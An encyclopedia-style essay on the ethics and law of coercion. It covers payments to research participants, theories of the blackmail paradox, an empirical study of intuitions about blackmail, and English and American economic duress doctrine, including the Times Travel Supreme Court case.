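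London (2019), in *Freedom From Subjection to the Will of Others*, replies that people may have a right not to be subject to someone else's will. If they do, the moral baseline is higher than Millum and Garnett assume, and the supposed offer is really a threat to leave people in poverty unless they serve purposes they don't share. London wants payments beyond compensation for time and expenses to stay low, so that people enrol because they value the treatment or the research. Millum and Garnett (2020), in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, answer that such a right would make the HIV study impermissible. Anderson thinks that a coercer must have deliberately removed the other person's acceptable alternatives, but Millum and Garnett regard this as mainly a dispute about how widely to use the word "coercion".

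Kiener (2019), in *Consent, Threats, and Offers*, argues that even a genuine offer can invalidate consent. In his example, the police are about to investigate Peter for a drug crime. A researcher who had nothing to do with the investigation can destroy critical evidence, and proposes to do so if Peter joins his research trial. Peter would otherwise face the investigation and has no right to escape it, so the proposal is an offer on both baselines. Kiener thinks Peter's consent is invalid because the researcher is misusing his power. The example may be persuasive partly because destroying evidence is wrong even as a favour. Peter's consent would be less clearly invalid if the researcher had instead proposed to pay for a good lawyer.

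Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, worry about large payments for a different reason. Someone who distrusts the researchers and doesn't want to take part may still find the money impossible to turn down. So Al and colleagues think it also matters how attractive accepting is. They suggest capping incentives at 100 euros until there is better evidence, and using regret and dropout rates as signs that people enrolled against their will.

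Critics of such limits say that low payments exploit participants. Al and colleagues reply that their limit applies only to incentives, which are paid on top of reimbursement for expenses and compensation for time and burdens. Because participants have no claim to an incentive, they are not exploited if they don't get one.

This reply assumes we can separate the incentive from the rest of the payment. Różyńska (2022), in *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants*, thinks we should abandon the category of incentives, because it reflects what researchers intend rather than what participants receive. She separates payments that cover losses from payments that leave participants with a net gain. If the gain is a reward, it should be proportionate to what they contribute, so four visits should earn twice as much as two similar ones. If it is a price, supply and demand determine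 it, although it still must not be exploitative. A committee that can't tell which euros are the incentive may apply the 100-euro limit to money that participants have earned.

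## The blackmail paradox

Blackmail is another proposal that can seem plainly wrong even when it leaves someone no worse off than he is entitled to be. Suppose an acquaintance finds out that a husband is having an affair. The acquaintance may lawfully tell the wife, keep quiet, or ask the husband for $10,000. But if he says he will tell the wife unless the husband pays him $10,000, he commits a crime.

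If the husband realises that the acquaintance knows, he may lawfully propose the same deal himself, offering the acquaintance $10,000 to say nothing. The legal scholar Sidney DeLong called this the second paradox of blackmail.

There is nothing strange in itself about lawful acts adding up to an unlawful one, although people sometimes state the puzzle that way. The philosopher Michael Clark points out that it can be legal to be drunk and legal to be in charge of a car, but illegal to do both at once. With the car, though, we know that the combination adds danger to other people. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, states the puzzle more exactly. Normally, if we may do something, we may also threaten to do it unless someone meets our terms, but blackmail seems to be an exception.

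### What the husband is entitled to

Suppose exposure would be as bad for the husband as losing $50,000, and an undisturbed secret counts as zero. Then paying gives a = −10,000 and refusing gives b = −50,000. If anyone who learns of the affair is morally permitted to tell his wife, he isn't entitled to secrecy, so the moral baseline is also −50,000. Refusing leaves him no worse off than he is entitled to be, so the demand is an offer.

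With a predictive baseline, the answer depends on what the acquaintance would have done had he not made the demand. If he would have kept quiet, n = 0 and the demand is a threat. If he was already going to tell the wife, n = −50,000 and the demand is an offer. Most people would call it blackmail in both cases.

We can defend the moral baseline for some secrets by saying that disclosure would be wrong even though it is lawful. In another of Berman's cases, someone sees a closeted gay man leaving a gay bar and demands $10,000 not to tell his friends and coworkers. Outing him would be legal, but many people think it would be wrong. If they are right, he is morally entitled to secrecy, n = 0, and the demand is a threat. We then only have to explain why the law bans the threat but permits the disclosure.

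There are several decent explanations. A ban on disclosure would restrict speech and be hard to draft and enforce. A blackmailer can also make further demands, whereas someone who reveals a secret can no longer use it as a threat. George Fletcher, a criminal law theorist, thinks this continuing power over the victim is central to the crime. But some threats expire. A judicial nominee might pay on the eve of his confirmation vote to hide that he once smoked marijuana, knowing nobody will care the day after.

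Leo Katz, another legal theorist, argues that we should judge the blackmailer by what he takes. He imagines a burglar who tells a man to open his safe or take a beating. The man chooses the beating because the safe's contents have great sentimental value. The next night, another burglar gives him the same choice and gets the same answer, but finds the combination and empties the safe instead of beating him. The man would rather have been beaten again, yet Katz thinks the burglar who beat him deserves the heavier punishment. On this view, the victim's preferences don't determine how serious a wrong is, and taking $10,000 from a blackmail victim can be a serious wrong even if he would rather pay than be exposed.

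Katz's account still requires the disclosure to be at least mildly wrong. The affair is a harder case because many people think telling the wife would be permissible. Most of the theories below try to explain this case.

### Nozick's unproductive exchange

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick compares a deal with what would have happened if the seller had nothing to do with the buyer. We can call that outcome the non-existence baseline. A shopper is better off than if the shopkeeper didn't exist. The husband who pays the blackmailer is at −10,000, but he would be at 0 if the blackmailer didn't exist.

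This comparison alone would count too many deals as unproductive. Suppose a neighbour plans to put up a building that will spoil your view. You would be better off if she didn't exist, but if she really wants the building, there is nothing wrong with paying her not to build it. So Nozick adds that when a seller merely agrees not to do something, the exchange is unproductive only if the seller planned the act solely to sell that promise. Paying the drummer who plays for pleasure is therefore productive, unlike paying the schemer.

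Berman gives a case of blackmail that seems to pass the test. A man leaves his mistress, who decides to tell his wife about the affair. Then she sees an advertisement for professional blackmailers and instead sells them his love letters, which they sell to him. Without the blackmailers, his wife would have found out. With the numbers above, he is $40,000 better off because they exist, so the exchange is productive. Nozick knew about complications like this and said it wasn't worth the effort to restate the test to exclude them.

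The test also rules out some harmless sales. A colleague says his daughter is selling Girl Scout cookies, and you buy four boxes because refusing might look bad at the office. You didn't want the cookies and would rather he had never mentioned them. The exchange is unproductive, but nobody thinks it should be a crime.

So Nozick needs another reason to ban unproductive exchanges, and critics have struggled to see what reason a libertarian could give. Berman suspects that the critics have misread Nozick, who introduced the idea while discussing how much the state owes people when it forbids something risky that they would otherwise be free to do. If the corresponding private deal would be unproductive, the state need only leave them as well off as before and doesn't owe them a share of the gain. On this reading, the test helps to set the compensation for a ban but doesn't justify the ban.

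### Other people's bargaining chips

James Lindgren proposed in 1984 that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer uses leverage that belongs to someone else. The acquaintance who blackmails the husband is settling the wife's grievance for his own profit, without asking her. By contrast, a driver who threatens to sue the man who damaged her car is using her own claim. Lindgren's account sorts many cases correctly, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether the husband is worse off than some baseline.

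But a blackmailer can also use leverage of his own. Suppose a group of Nazis says it will march through Skokie, a town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay it a large sum. This looks like blackmail, yet the Nazis are bargaining with their own right to march. They aren't selling anyone else's claim, because nobody else could have made them march if they had decided not to.

Lindgren has conceded that his theory doesn't fully explain why it is wrong to use another person's leverage. If the wife's claim matters so much, an acquaintance who keeps quiet without being paid also seems to waste it, yet hardly anyone thinks he should go to prison.

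### Digging up dirt and burying it again

Economists usually approve of voluntary exchanges, and the husband may well prefer to pay. Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman tried to explain why economists should still disapprove of blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer spends $200 investigating a man and charges him $300 for silence. Ginsburg and Shechtman describe the blackmailer as "digging up dirt, at real resource cost, and then reburying it". The $300 only changes hands and the secret stays secret, so the $200 spent on the investigation is wasted.

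This argument moves the baseline back to before the blackmailer starts to investigate. His silence is worth paying for only after he learns the secret.

But the acquaintance may have learned about the affair by walking past a restaurant window, in which case he spent nothing to find out and there is no waste to prevent. Ginsburg and Shechtman reply that if the husband refuses, exposing him is worth the expense only as an investment in future blackmail. This isn't convincing because, as the economist Steven Shavell points out, posting a document costs almost nothing, and the acquaintance might do it out of spite.

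Shavell also argues that people who fear blackmail will take excessive precautions or give up innocent activities that might embarrass them. This argument applies to secrets discovered by chance, but only if they are innocent. An economist might be glad if fear of blackmail discouraged fraud or burglary. Richard Posner considered seven kinds of secret and found the balance of costs and benefits unclear for undetected crimes and for immoral acts that the law doesn't punish. He preferred to keep the ban partly because changing the law takes political effort.

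Richard Epstein imagined blackmail as a legitimate business, run by a company called Blackmail, Inc. that advertises for secrets. Its victims would sometimes steal to pay it, and it would coach them in deceiving their families so that the secrets kept their value. But a man who pays to hide that he wets the bed isn't defrauding anyone. Nor do the thefts justify banning blackmail, since many people have stolen to buy jewellery and that is no reason to ban jewellers.

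### Making the threat wrongful

Most of the remaining accounts are attempts to show that the blackmailer coerces his victim, or comes close to it. Joel Feinberg argued that the law may ban blackmail only where it could properly impose a duty to reveal the secret or to keep it. He thought citizens have a duty to report crimes, so nobody may sell silence about a murder. He also thought some disclosures should count as invasions of privacy, so nobody may demand money to withhold them. But he found no duty either to reveal an affair or to keep it secret, and concluded that blackmail over an affair should be legal.

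Gorr called that conclusion "astonishing". He argued that telling the wife must be either right or wrong, even if outsiders can't tell which. If telling her is wrong, the acquaintance is threatening to do wrong, and if staying silent is wrong, he is offering to do wrong. Scott Altman objected that, even if this is so, the person wronged might be the wife. Berman adds that someone who honestly couldn't decide whether to tell her might toss a coin without doing anything wrong, so Gorr still has to explain why it is wrong to let the decision depend on whether the husband pays.

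Altman's own account uses as its baseline what the blackmailer would have done if he couldn't have made the proposal. Elhauge also relies on this comparison. If the blackmailer would have kept quiet without being paid, then demanding money for silence is coercive, provided the silence is important to the victim. Berman's counterexample is a man who is about to take an old lawnmower to the dump when a collector walks up. The man asks for $100, though he would happily have given the mower away if he couldn't have sold it. The mower may be very important to the collector because it would complete a collection, but it is hard to believe that the man coerces the collector by naming a price.

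### Berman's evidence of bad motive

Berman argues that the blackmailer usually does threaten something wrong, because whether an act is wrong can depend on the beliefs or motives of the person doing it. His 1998 version was about motives. In his 2011 version, someone who knowingly harms another person wrongs him unless he reasonably believes, after proper thought, that moral reasons permit the harm. Berman came to prefer beliefs because a person who knows that he ought to reveal a secret might not wrong the husband by revealing it, even out of spite.

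A friend may tell the wife after thinking hard about her, the husband and their children, and deciding that she ought to know. Someone who tells her without believing that she ought to know wrongs the husband.

The acquaintance's demand for money is evidence about which of these he is. Few people think this hard about a question unless they mean to act on the answer, and he would stay silent for $10,000 whatever the answer is. So he probably hasn't come to believe that telling her is permissible. If he hasn't, telling her would be wrong, and so would threatening to tell her.

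This amounts to raising the moral baseline. The husband is entitled not to be exposed by someone who doesn't believe that exposing him is justified, even though he isn't entitled to secrecy from everyone. With this blackmailer, then, n = 0 and the demand is a threat.

The same reasoning separates the two drummers. Berman discusses a landowner who will put up something her neighbour hates unless he pays. If she wants it for its own sake, her enjoyment can justify the harm to him, but nothing justifies that harm if she values it only as a threat. It can be hard to tell which is true. Demanding exactly what a planned wind turbine would save her in energy suggests that she really wants the turbine, whereas demanding money not to install an ugly sculpture is more suspicious.

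The evidence can also mislead. Suppose a close friend of the wife has concluded, after painful thought, that the wife ought to know. The friend's child then needs an emergency operation, so she asks the husband for the money in return for her silence. He refuses, and she tells the wife with some relief. She made the same demand as any other blackmailer, but she believed throughout that disclosure was right. Berman accepts that the disclosure doesn't wrong the husband. On his account, her proposal is wrong because she offered to hide something she thought she should reveal. This means the husband received a wrongful offer, but most people mean something else when they call him the victim of blackmail.

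Berman reaches a similar conclusion about someone who demands money for not reporting a crime. He thinks the wrong is in keeping silent, since the criminal has no claim to escape justice. The demand therefore isn't coercive in his view, though he still wants it to be a serious offence. So even if his theory is right, some of the clearest cases of blackmail are offers on a moral baseline.

His theory does help with the second paradox. When the husband suggests a payment, the acquaintance has done nothing that reveals his own beliefs. He may have intended to keep quiet anyway. But if the acquaintance hinted until the husband understood, a court can treat the hints as a demand.

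### Westen on purpose

Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, thinks that many cases aren't paradoxical because the threatened disclosure would be unlawful, though not a crime. But some hard cases remain, such as a demand that a celebrity pay to hide an affair that anyone may lawfully write about. He traces the ban in these cases to people's intuition that someone who causes harm as a lesser evil is still culpable if his purpose is to cause that harm. The same intuition supports the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from harm that is a side effect.

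Westen offers this to explain the ban, not to defend it, because he thinks lawmakers are misapplying the intuition. But the explanation seems not to cover blackmailers who have no wish to hurt anyone. Suppose a tabloid will pay $1,000 for the celebrity's secret, and the man who knows it offers to sell it to her for the same price. If she refuses, he will sell it to the tabloid for the money, and the harm to her is a side effect. Lindgren still thinks this looks like classic blackmail. Others would legalise it, and Berman thinks the case for this is strong where the sale to the tabloid is lawful, because the proposal only gives the celebrity first refusal.

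### The case for legalisation

Libertarians such as Murray Rothbard and Walter Block accept what the moral baseline implies. They think what people are owed depends on their rights over their bodies and property. A robber's victim who is told "your money or your life" has a right to both. The husband owns his money but not what other people know about him. They conclude that the blackmailer is selling a service and that the law should allow it.

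Berman replies that this argument depends on the premise that the state may punish only violence and threats of violence against people or their property, which most theorists of criminal law reject. Block compares the blackmailer to a baker who won't hand over bread without payment. The comparison fails if the blackmailer would wrong his victim by carrying out the threat, because the baker wrongs nobody by keeping his bread.

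Joseph Isenbergh makes a more practical case against criminal penalties. If courts simply refused to enforce contracts for silence, a blackmailer could take the money and talk anyway, so his promise would be worth little and he couldn't charge much for it. Making blackmail a crime may help him, because it gives him a reason to keep the whole matter quiet and so makes his promise more believable. This argument seems weaker for a professional blackmailer who wants a reputation for keeping his word. Fernando Gómez and Juan-José Ganuza built a formal model that favours a criminal ban over letting victims sue for their money back, but Berman objects that it assumes victims can sue without expense or other burden. A husband who goes to court may have to pay a lawyer and make his affair public.

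Dominiak and Wysocki (2026), in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail*, argue on libertarian grounds that even Rothbard and Block should ban some blackmail, because it is fraud. On the libertarian view, a man may lie about what is in a box and may sell the box, but he may not sell a box of scrap metal by saying that it contains a radio. Similarly, a blackmailer who doesn't intend to tell the wife is lying about his plans in order to get the husband's money. Dominiak and Wysocki apply this argument both to blackmailers who have decided to keep quiet and to those who haven't decided what they will do.

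The obvious problem with this account is that a blackmailer who fully intends to ruin the husband hasn't lied, so his demand is lawful. He could even lawfully keep demanding more, as long as he was sincere each time. Dominiak and Wysocki accept this. They say they are explaining which blackmail libertarians should ban, and that a lawful blackmailer may be morally worse than an unlawful one.

They also argue that their rule is efficient. They think a ban hurts victims in a society where every blackmailer is sincere, because the blackmailers would reveal the secrets and the victims couldn't pay to stop them. But if every blackmailer is bluffing, a ban helps victims, who would otherwise pay to prevent something that wouldn't happen.

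The second half of this argument seems to confuse what a blackmailer would do if the husband refused to pay with what he would do if he could never ask. A sincere blackmailer will tell the wife in the first case, but he might not in the second. His only reason for exposing people who refuse might be to frighten his next victim, just as the scheming drummer drums only to wear you down. For such a blackmailer, the baseline is 0 and a ban would protect the husband. Dominiak and Wysocki themselves quote Altman's observation that many blackmailers would not reveal the information if they couldn't negotiate.

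### What people think should be a crime

Many of these theorists appeal to what most people would call blackmail, but few have checked what people think. In *Competing Theories of Blackmail* (2010), Robinson, Cahill and Bartels tested several of the theories on 129 people with an average age of 25. Participants read eleven short scenarios in which Brian demands something from Victor, and answered questions about the features that matter to each theory, such as whether Brian's main reason for carrying out the threat would be wrongful. They then rated whether Brian deserved any criminal liability, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely).

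The table gives the mean ratings and the theorists whose accounts predicted the opposite result. Isenbergh's entry is based on his suggestion that any ban should cover secrets about crimes and civil wrongs, and secrets the blackmailer learned outside an existing relationship.

| Brian's proposal | Mean rating | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,000 or I report that you killed a man | 2.5 | none |
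| Pay for the car you damaged or I sue | −2.5 | none |
| Come to work sober, get treatment and give to charity, or I report your drinking | −1.6 | Lindgren |
| Pay $10,000 or I reveal that your cupcakes come from a cheap mix | 1.3 | Feinberg |
| Pay $4,000 for my work or I publish a damaging biography | 0.2 | result unclear |
| Pay $500 or I expose your cheating in a police entrance exam | 1.6 | Fletcher |
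| Withdraw your police application or I expose your cheating | −1.1 | Feinberg, Lindgren, Isenbergh |
| Cut down your tree or I post sexual photos of you online | 2.3 | Fletcher, Isenbergh |
| Pay $1,000 or I tell our anti-smoking boss that you smoke | 0.7 | Feinberg, Fletcher, Isenbergh |
| Pay $1 or I report that you killed a man | 1.5 | Katz, Fletcher |
| Pay a mortgage penalty or the bank forecloses | −0.5 | Berman, Katz |

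If we leave out the biography scenario, where people were split, Berman's theory matched nine of the ten results. Katz's and Lindgren's theories each matched eight, Feinberg's and Isenbergh's each matched seven, and Fletcher's matched six. A one-scenario gap is small, and none of the scenarios involved the standard case, a threat to reveal an affair.

The study also provides little evidence about support for legalisation. Robinson and colleagues used the first two scenarios to screen people, and excluded 35 who gave unexpected answers to one or both. Twenty-one of them had declined to hold Brian liable for demanding $1,000 to hide a killing, which is what someone who wanted to legalise blackmail would do. The researchers reply that these people's other answers looked more like confusion than a principled position.

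Berman's theory failed in the mortgage case. Brian, a banker in love with Victor's wife, may either refinance Victor's loan or impose a penalty. He chooses the penalty because he hopes that losing the house will end the marriage. When asked separately about his motive, people rated his reason for foreclosing as wrongful (a mean of 1.5), but they still leaned against criminal liability. A bad motive doesn't seem to be enough for criminal liability when someone demands money that his employer may properly charge.

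The two cheating cases are hard to explain with any simple baseline test. Brian has the same evidence in both and threatens the same exposure, so b is the same, and there is no obvious reason for n to differ. Yet the mean rating is 1.6 when he asks Victor for $500 and −1.1 when he asks him to withdraw. People also thought Brian's reason for exposing Victor would be wrongful if he had asked for money (1.3), but not if he had asked him to withdraw (−1.5).

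Only the approach of the Model Penal Code, a model statute whose general approach 19 American jurisdictions follow, matched all ten results. It excuses someone who believes the accusation is true and only wants the other person to do something reasonably related to it, such as righting a wrong or giving up a job he isn't fit for. It excuses Brian when he asks a cheat to withdraw from the police, but not when he asks the cheat for $500.

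## Economic duress and illegitimate pressure in contract law

When someone gives in to a demand, a criminal court may have to decide whether to punish the person who made it, and a civil court may have to decide whether the resulting deal is still binding. English judges once set contracts aside for duress only when someone had used or threatened violence or detention. In the 1970s they began to do the same for commercial pressure, under the name of economic duress.

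The UK Supreme Court judges Hodge and Burrows (2021), in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd*, agree that someone claiming economic duress has to prove three things:

- The other party put illegitimate pressure on her.
- The pressure caused her to enter the contract.
- She had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

Bird (2026) explains in *GB Europe Management Services Limited v RMH Asset GmbH* that the second element concerns what led this particular person to agree, while the third concerns what alternatives a reasonable person would have seen. Someone who panics and signs when she could easily have gone to another supplier satisfies the second but not the third. A person who proves all three elements may cancel the contract, but she can lose this right if she affirms the contract after the pressure has ended, for example by carrying on as if it were binding.

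Garske (2026) points out in *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure* that a victim of duress knows what she is doing and chooses the lesser evil. For this reason, judges have largely stopped saying that duress overbears the victim's will. A customer who pays a monopolist's high price also knowingly chooses the lesser evil. To tell the two cases apart, courts have to decide which pressure is illegitimate, and they usually start with what each party already owes the other.

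### What the contract already promises

Suppose a builder has agreed to refit a shop for 10,000 before its opening day. A week before the opening, he says he will walk out unless the owner pays another 2,000. A late opening would cost her 8,000. If we count the refit on the agreed terms as zero, paying gives a = −2,000 and refusing gives b = −8,000. The contract entitles her to the refit at the agreed price, so the baseline is n = 0 and the builder is making a threat.

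Now suppose they have no contract, and he asks for 12,000 when she had hoped to pay 10,000. Her payoffs are the same, but she is entitled only to her unfinished shop because he owes her nothing. So n = −8,000, and his price is an offer even if he is the only builder in town.

English courts mostly use a moral baseline with legal rights in place of moral ones. A threat to break a contract is the main example of economic duress in the case law, while a refusal to make a new contract is hardly ever duress. The baseline also deals with the price rises that were a problem for Nozick's account, because a shop that has sold bread for 10 lira all year hasn't promised to keep that price. English judges have left the control of monopolies to Parliament, and they don't treat unequal bargaining power as a reason in itself to undo a contract.

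In the New Zealand case *Dold v Murphy* (2020), three men owned a tourism company, and a buyer offered 112 million Australian dollars for it. Murphy owned 6.2%, so his share was about 6.9 million. He refused to sell unless each of the other two paid him an extra 2 million, and they reluctantly agreed. Dold, one of the two, later sued to get his 2 million back and lost. Murphy had never promised to sell, so his refusal would only have left the others with the company they already owned. Lord Burrows adds that Dold seems to have had a reasonable alternative, since he could have kept his shares.

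The rule about broken contracts may have an exception for honest threats to break them. In *DSND Subsea v Petroleum Geo-Services*, a 1999–2000 dispute over offshore work, the judge said the contractor had behaved reasonably and in good faith in a very difficult situation. Garske thinks a general exception for honest threats is possible but improbable.

A baseline set by a contract is harder to manipulate than one set by a forecast. A builder who predictably walks out on every customer still owes each of them the refit he agreed to. But the stronger party can often write the contract. If it lets him leave with a month's notice, the other party's baseline drops when the notice period ends.

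### The airline and the travel agent

Times Travel was a Birmingham travel agent that sold almost nothing except flights to Pakistan, and Pakistan International Airlines was the only airline flying there directly from the UK. The agent's business depended on a contract that the airline could end at a month's notice. The airline's barrister later accepted that the contract was one-sided.

The two fell out over commission. Times Travel said that the airline had wrongly stopped paying three kinds:

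| Commission | Approximate claim, before interest | Was it owed? |
|---|---|---|
| 9% basic commission after October 2010 | £1,215,000 | yes |
| An additional "overriding" commission after June 2008 | £250,000–300,000 | no |
| Commission on fuel surcharges before October 2010 | £57,000 | yes |

Other agents sued the airline, but it pressured Times Travel into not suing. On 14 September 2012 the airline gave all its UK agents notice that their contracts would end on 31 October, and proposed to reappoint them on new terms. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agent out of business. The existing contract allowed both the notice and the cut.

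One of the agent's two directors had seen a draft of the new contract that month. He asked to take a copy away to discuss with his son, the other director, and to get legal advice, but the airline refused. On 24 September Times Travel signed the contract, which released the airline from every claim for past commission.

Times Travel sued at the end of 2014, asking to cancel the new contract and recover the money. In 2017 the High Court judge, Warren, found economic duress and let it cancel the contract. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2019 because Times Travel hadn't proved that the airline acted in bad faith. Warren had accepted that the airline genuinely, though wrongly, believed it no longer owed the 9% commission. He thought the fuel surcharge claim was so strong that Times Travel could have won it without a trial, but he made no finding of bad faith there either. In 2021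 all five Supreme Court judges ruled for the airline, though they split four to one over the reason.

Nobody disputed that the pressure caused Times Travel to sign or that the company had no reasonable alternative. The only question was whether the pressure was illegitimate.

Suppose that staying in business was worth £2 million to Times Travel, and that its valid claims were worth £1.2 million. If we count having both as zero, signing gives a = −£1.2 million and refusing gives b = −£2 million. The law entitled Times Travel to its past commission but not to any tickets after October, so its legal baseline was −£2 million and the new contract was an offer.

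A predictive baseline gives a different answer. The airline evidently wanted to keep selling through its agents, since it proposed to reappoint them. One of its witnesses accepted that it had served the notice in order to make agents lose their claims. Without that aim it would probably have kept supplying tickets, so n is close to 0 and the proposal was a threat. (Elhauge's test for contrived threats seems to point the same way.)

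### When a lawful threat is duress

All five judges in Times Travel's case held that a lawful threat can sometimes be duress. Earlier courts had spoken of "illegitimate" pressure and not just unlawful pressure, the crime of blackmail covers threats of lawful acts, and people had already escaped contracts made under such threats. If courts looked only at legal rights, Times Travel would have had no case, because carrying out a lawful threat can't leave the other party with less than the law entitles her to.

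Critics, including the legal scholars Graham Virgo, Paul Davies and William Day, wanted the court to abolish duress by lawful threats. A rule against unlawful threats is easy to apply, but judges who go beyond it seem to have only their own sense of decent behaviour to guide them. The Supreme Court tried to limit this danger by keeping the category small. Hodge and Burrows agree that when the threatened act is lawful, the court should ask what could justify the demand, and that commercial self-interest normally does.

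Lord Hodge found two kinds of case in which English law had recognised duress by a lawful threat. In one, someone uses knowledge of a crime to get something from the criminal or a close relative. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son forged his father's signature on promissory notes. The bank let the father understand that the son might face transportation for life, and the father agreed to cover the debt. In a 1937 case, a finance company got a guarantee from a family firm by hinting that it would prosecute one brother for forgery. The company knew the other brother feared that a prosecution would kill their sick father. The courts refused to enforce either agreement, even though neither family had any right to stop a prosecution and both proposals were therefore offers on a legal baseline.

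In the other kind, someone who already faces a legal claim uses improper means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, then makes her give up the claim. Lord Hodge's examples are *Borrelli v Ting* and a shipping case, *The Cenk K*.

### Stolen cigarettes and forged votes

The tobacco company Gallaher delivered a consignment of cigarettes to the wrong warehouse of a wholesaler, CTN Cash and Carry. Thieves took the cigarettes before Gallaher could move them. Gallaher believed that the loss legally fell on CTN and demanded the price, about £17,000. When CTN refused, Gallaher threatened to stop giving it credit on future orders. Gallaher was the only distributor of several popular brands, so CTN couldn't easily go elsewhere. CTN paid and then sued to get the money back.

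CTN lost in *C.T.N. Cash and Carry Ltd v Gallaher Ltd*. Steyn (1993), who gave the leading judgment, relied on the fact that Gallaher could refuse credit for any reason or none. He also thought it "critically important" that Gallaher honestly, though wrongly, believed CTN owed the money. Gallaher kept the £17,000 after discovering its mistake.

The other case involved a dishonest man, James Ting. Saville (2010) recounts in *Cosimo Borelli and others v James Henry Ting and others* that Ting had run Akai Holdings, an electronics group that collapsed owing over $1 billion more than it owned. The liquidators had little money to investigate, so they planned to raise about HK$46.6 million by selling the company's stock exchange listing, but they needed shareholders' approval by 31 December 2002.

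Ting controlled 5.2% of the shares, enough to defeat the plan at the shareholders' meeting. He had already refused to help the liquidators, despite a legal duty to do so. When the chairman of the meeting rejected his representatives' papers, Ting had someone forge his signature on new ones and got a messenger to swear that they were genuine. The liquidators asked a court to disallow his votes, but three judges in turn became unavailable. On 30 December the liquidators gave in. They promised to stop investigating Ting and never to sue him, and he dropped his opposition.

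The Privy Council, which hears appeals from Bermuda, held that this agreement didn't bind the liquidators. Ting had given them only what he "should have done from the outset", so their baseline was an insolvency in which he cooperated and didn't block the sale for improper reasons. Compared with that baseline, refusing his terms would have cost them the HK$46.6 million, so his proposal was a threat. CTN had no comparable right to credit from Gallaher.

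The date of the baseline matters more in *The Cenk K* (2012). Shipowners had agreed to carry scrap metal to China, then hired the ship out to someone else. They assured the customers that they would find another ship and pay for any loss, so the customers didn't look for one themselves. When it was too late for the customers to find one, the owners said they would provide a replacement only if the customers gave up their claim for damages.

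The owners had probably never bound themselves to provide the replacement ship. Their final demand was an offer if we measure the customers' rights just before it, when they weren't entitled to the replacement, but a threat if we measure from before the owners broke the original contract, when the customers were entitled to a ship on time. The judge, Cooke, thought it would be very odd if a threatened breach could amount to duress but a past breach, followed by conduct that left the victim with no way out, could not.

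The landlord who cuts off the heating in November and charges for it in December raises the same problem. A legal baseline can resolve it where a forecast could not, because the court can measure from the last moment before someone broke a legal duty.

| Case | Pressure | Demand | Source of the weakness | Duress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Williams v Bayley* | prosecute the son | take on his debt | the son's forgery | yes |
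| *CTN* | stop giving credit | pay £17,000 | a sole distributor | no |
| *Borrelli* | block the sale | drop all claims | non-cooperation and forgery | yes |
| *The Cenk K* | provide no second ship | drop the damages claim | a broken contract and false assurances | yes |
| *Dold* | refuse to sell shares | pay 2 million each | the need for every owner's consent | no |
| *Times Travel* | end the agency | drop the commission claims | a sole airline and a lawful cut in tickets | no |

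Setting the baseline at an earlier date doesn't help Times Travel much. The airline had broken its contract by withholding commission, but Times Travel was vulnerable mainly because it depended on one airline that was free to stop dealing with it. No choice of date explains *Williams v Bayley*, because the father was never entitled to have his son escape prosecution.

### If the airline had known it owed the money

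The Supreme Court judges disagreed about a hypothetical case in which the airline knew that it owed the commission. Lord Burrows thought Times Travel would then have won, but Lord Hodge, with whom the other three judges agreed, thought it would still have lost.

In Lord Burrows's view, a demand that someone give up a claim is unjustified when two conditions hold. The person making the demand must have deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability to it, and must be acting in bad faith, meaning that he has no defence to the claim and doesn't genuinely believe he has one. The airline met the first condition by cutting the tickets from 300 to 60.

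Lord Hodge replied that a monopolist may lawfully say "pay me £1 million or I won't deal with you", although it knows it has no prior right to the money. He saw no difference in principle if it asks its trading partner to give up a £1 million claim instead. He also thought bad faith would be hard to prove, because lawyers often disagree about who owes what, and companies settle most disputes without finding out. In his view, illegitimate pressure required something worse than hard bargaining, such as Ting's forgery or the shipowners' misleading assurances.

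Lord Burrows answered that before two companies agree on a price, neither has a right to the other's money, so there is nothing to be dishonest about, whereas an existing debt gives the court a fixed standard for judging honesty. He didn't think defendants could win just by claiming to have believed in their defence, since a court would want more evidence the more unreasonable the belief was. He objected in turn that judges would disagree about which conduct is "reprehensible", the word Lord Hodge used.

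Neither judge's position follows from the legal baseline. What the airline owed didn't depend on what it believed, so Times Travel's n is −2 million whether the airline was honest or lying. Lord Burrows's rule depends instead on what the airline would take if the agent complied. Leo Katz similarly judges a blackmailer by what he takes rather than by what he threatens. Lord Burrows's rule would protect people from a few proposals that leave them no worse off than their rights require.

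Lord Hodge seems right that the two £1 million demands put the same pressure on the trading partner. But his own test doesn't easily explain why the airline's conduct wasn't reprehensible. The airline cut off most of the agent's supply to extract a waiver, and Lord Burrows thought this fitted Lord Hodge's description of improper manoeuvring. The best explanation may be that Ting and the shipowners put their victims in a weak position by breaking legal duties, while the airline used only its contractual powers.

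Lord Burrows also considered broader tests, including the contract scholar Hugh Beale's suggestion of asking whether a demand goes well beyond what is "normal or legitimate" in commercial life. He rejected that test as too uncertain. "Normal" has the same ambiguity here as in Nozick's baseline, since sharp practice can be common in a trade without being acceptable.

### The American and Australian rules

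The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law from 1981, builds its rule around improper threats. Section 175 lets someone cancel a contract if the other party's improper threat induced her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. Section 176 then lists threats that are improper even if the resulting terms are fair:

- a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), or a threat that would itself be one if it succeeded in obtaining property;
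- a threat of criminal prosecution;
- a threat, made in bad faith, to bring a civil lawsuit;
- a threat that breaches the duty of good faith under a contract with the recipient.

The second item covers the forger's father. The fourth changes the baseline in the builder case. The list doesn't include breach of contract as such, so the answer depends on whether the builder is acting in good faith. His demand for another 2,000 may be proper if his costs have unexpectedly doubled, but not if he is only taking advantage of the opening date. English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts, which is why Lord Hodge found little guidance in the fourth item. He expected American and Canadian courts to be more open to claims about demands made in bad faith.

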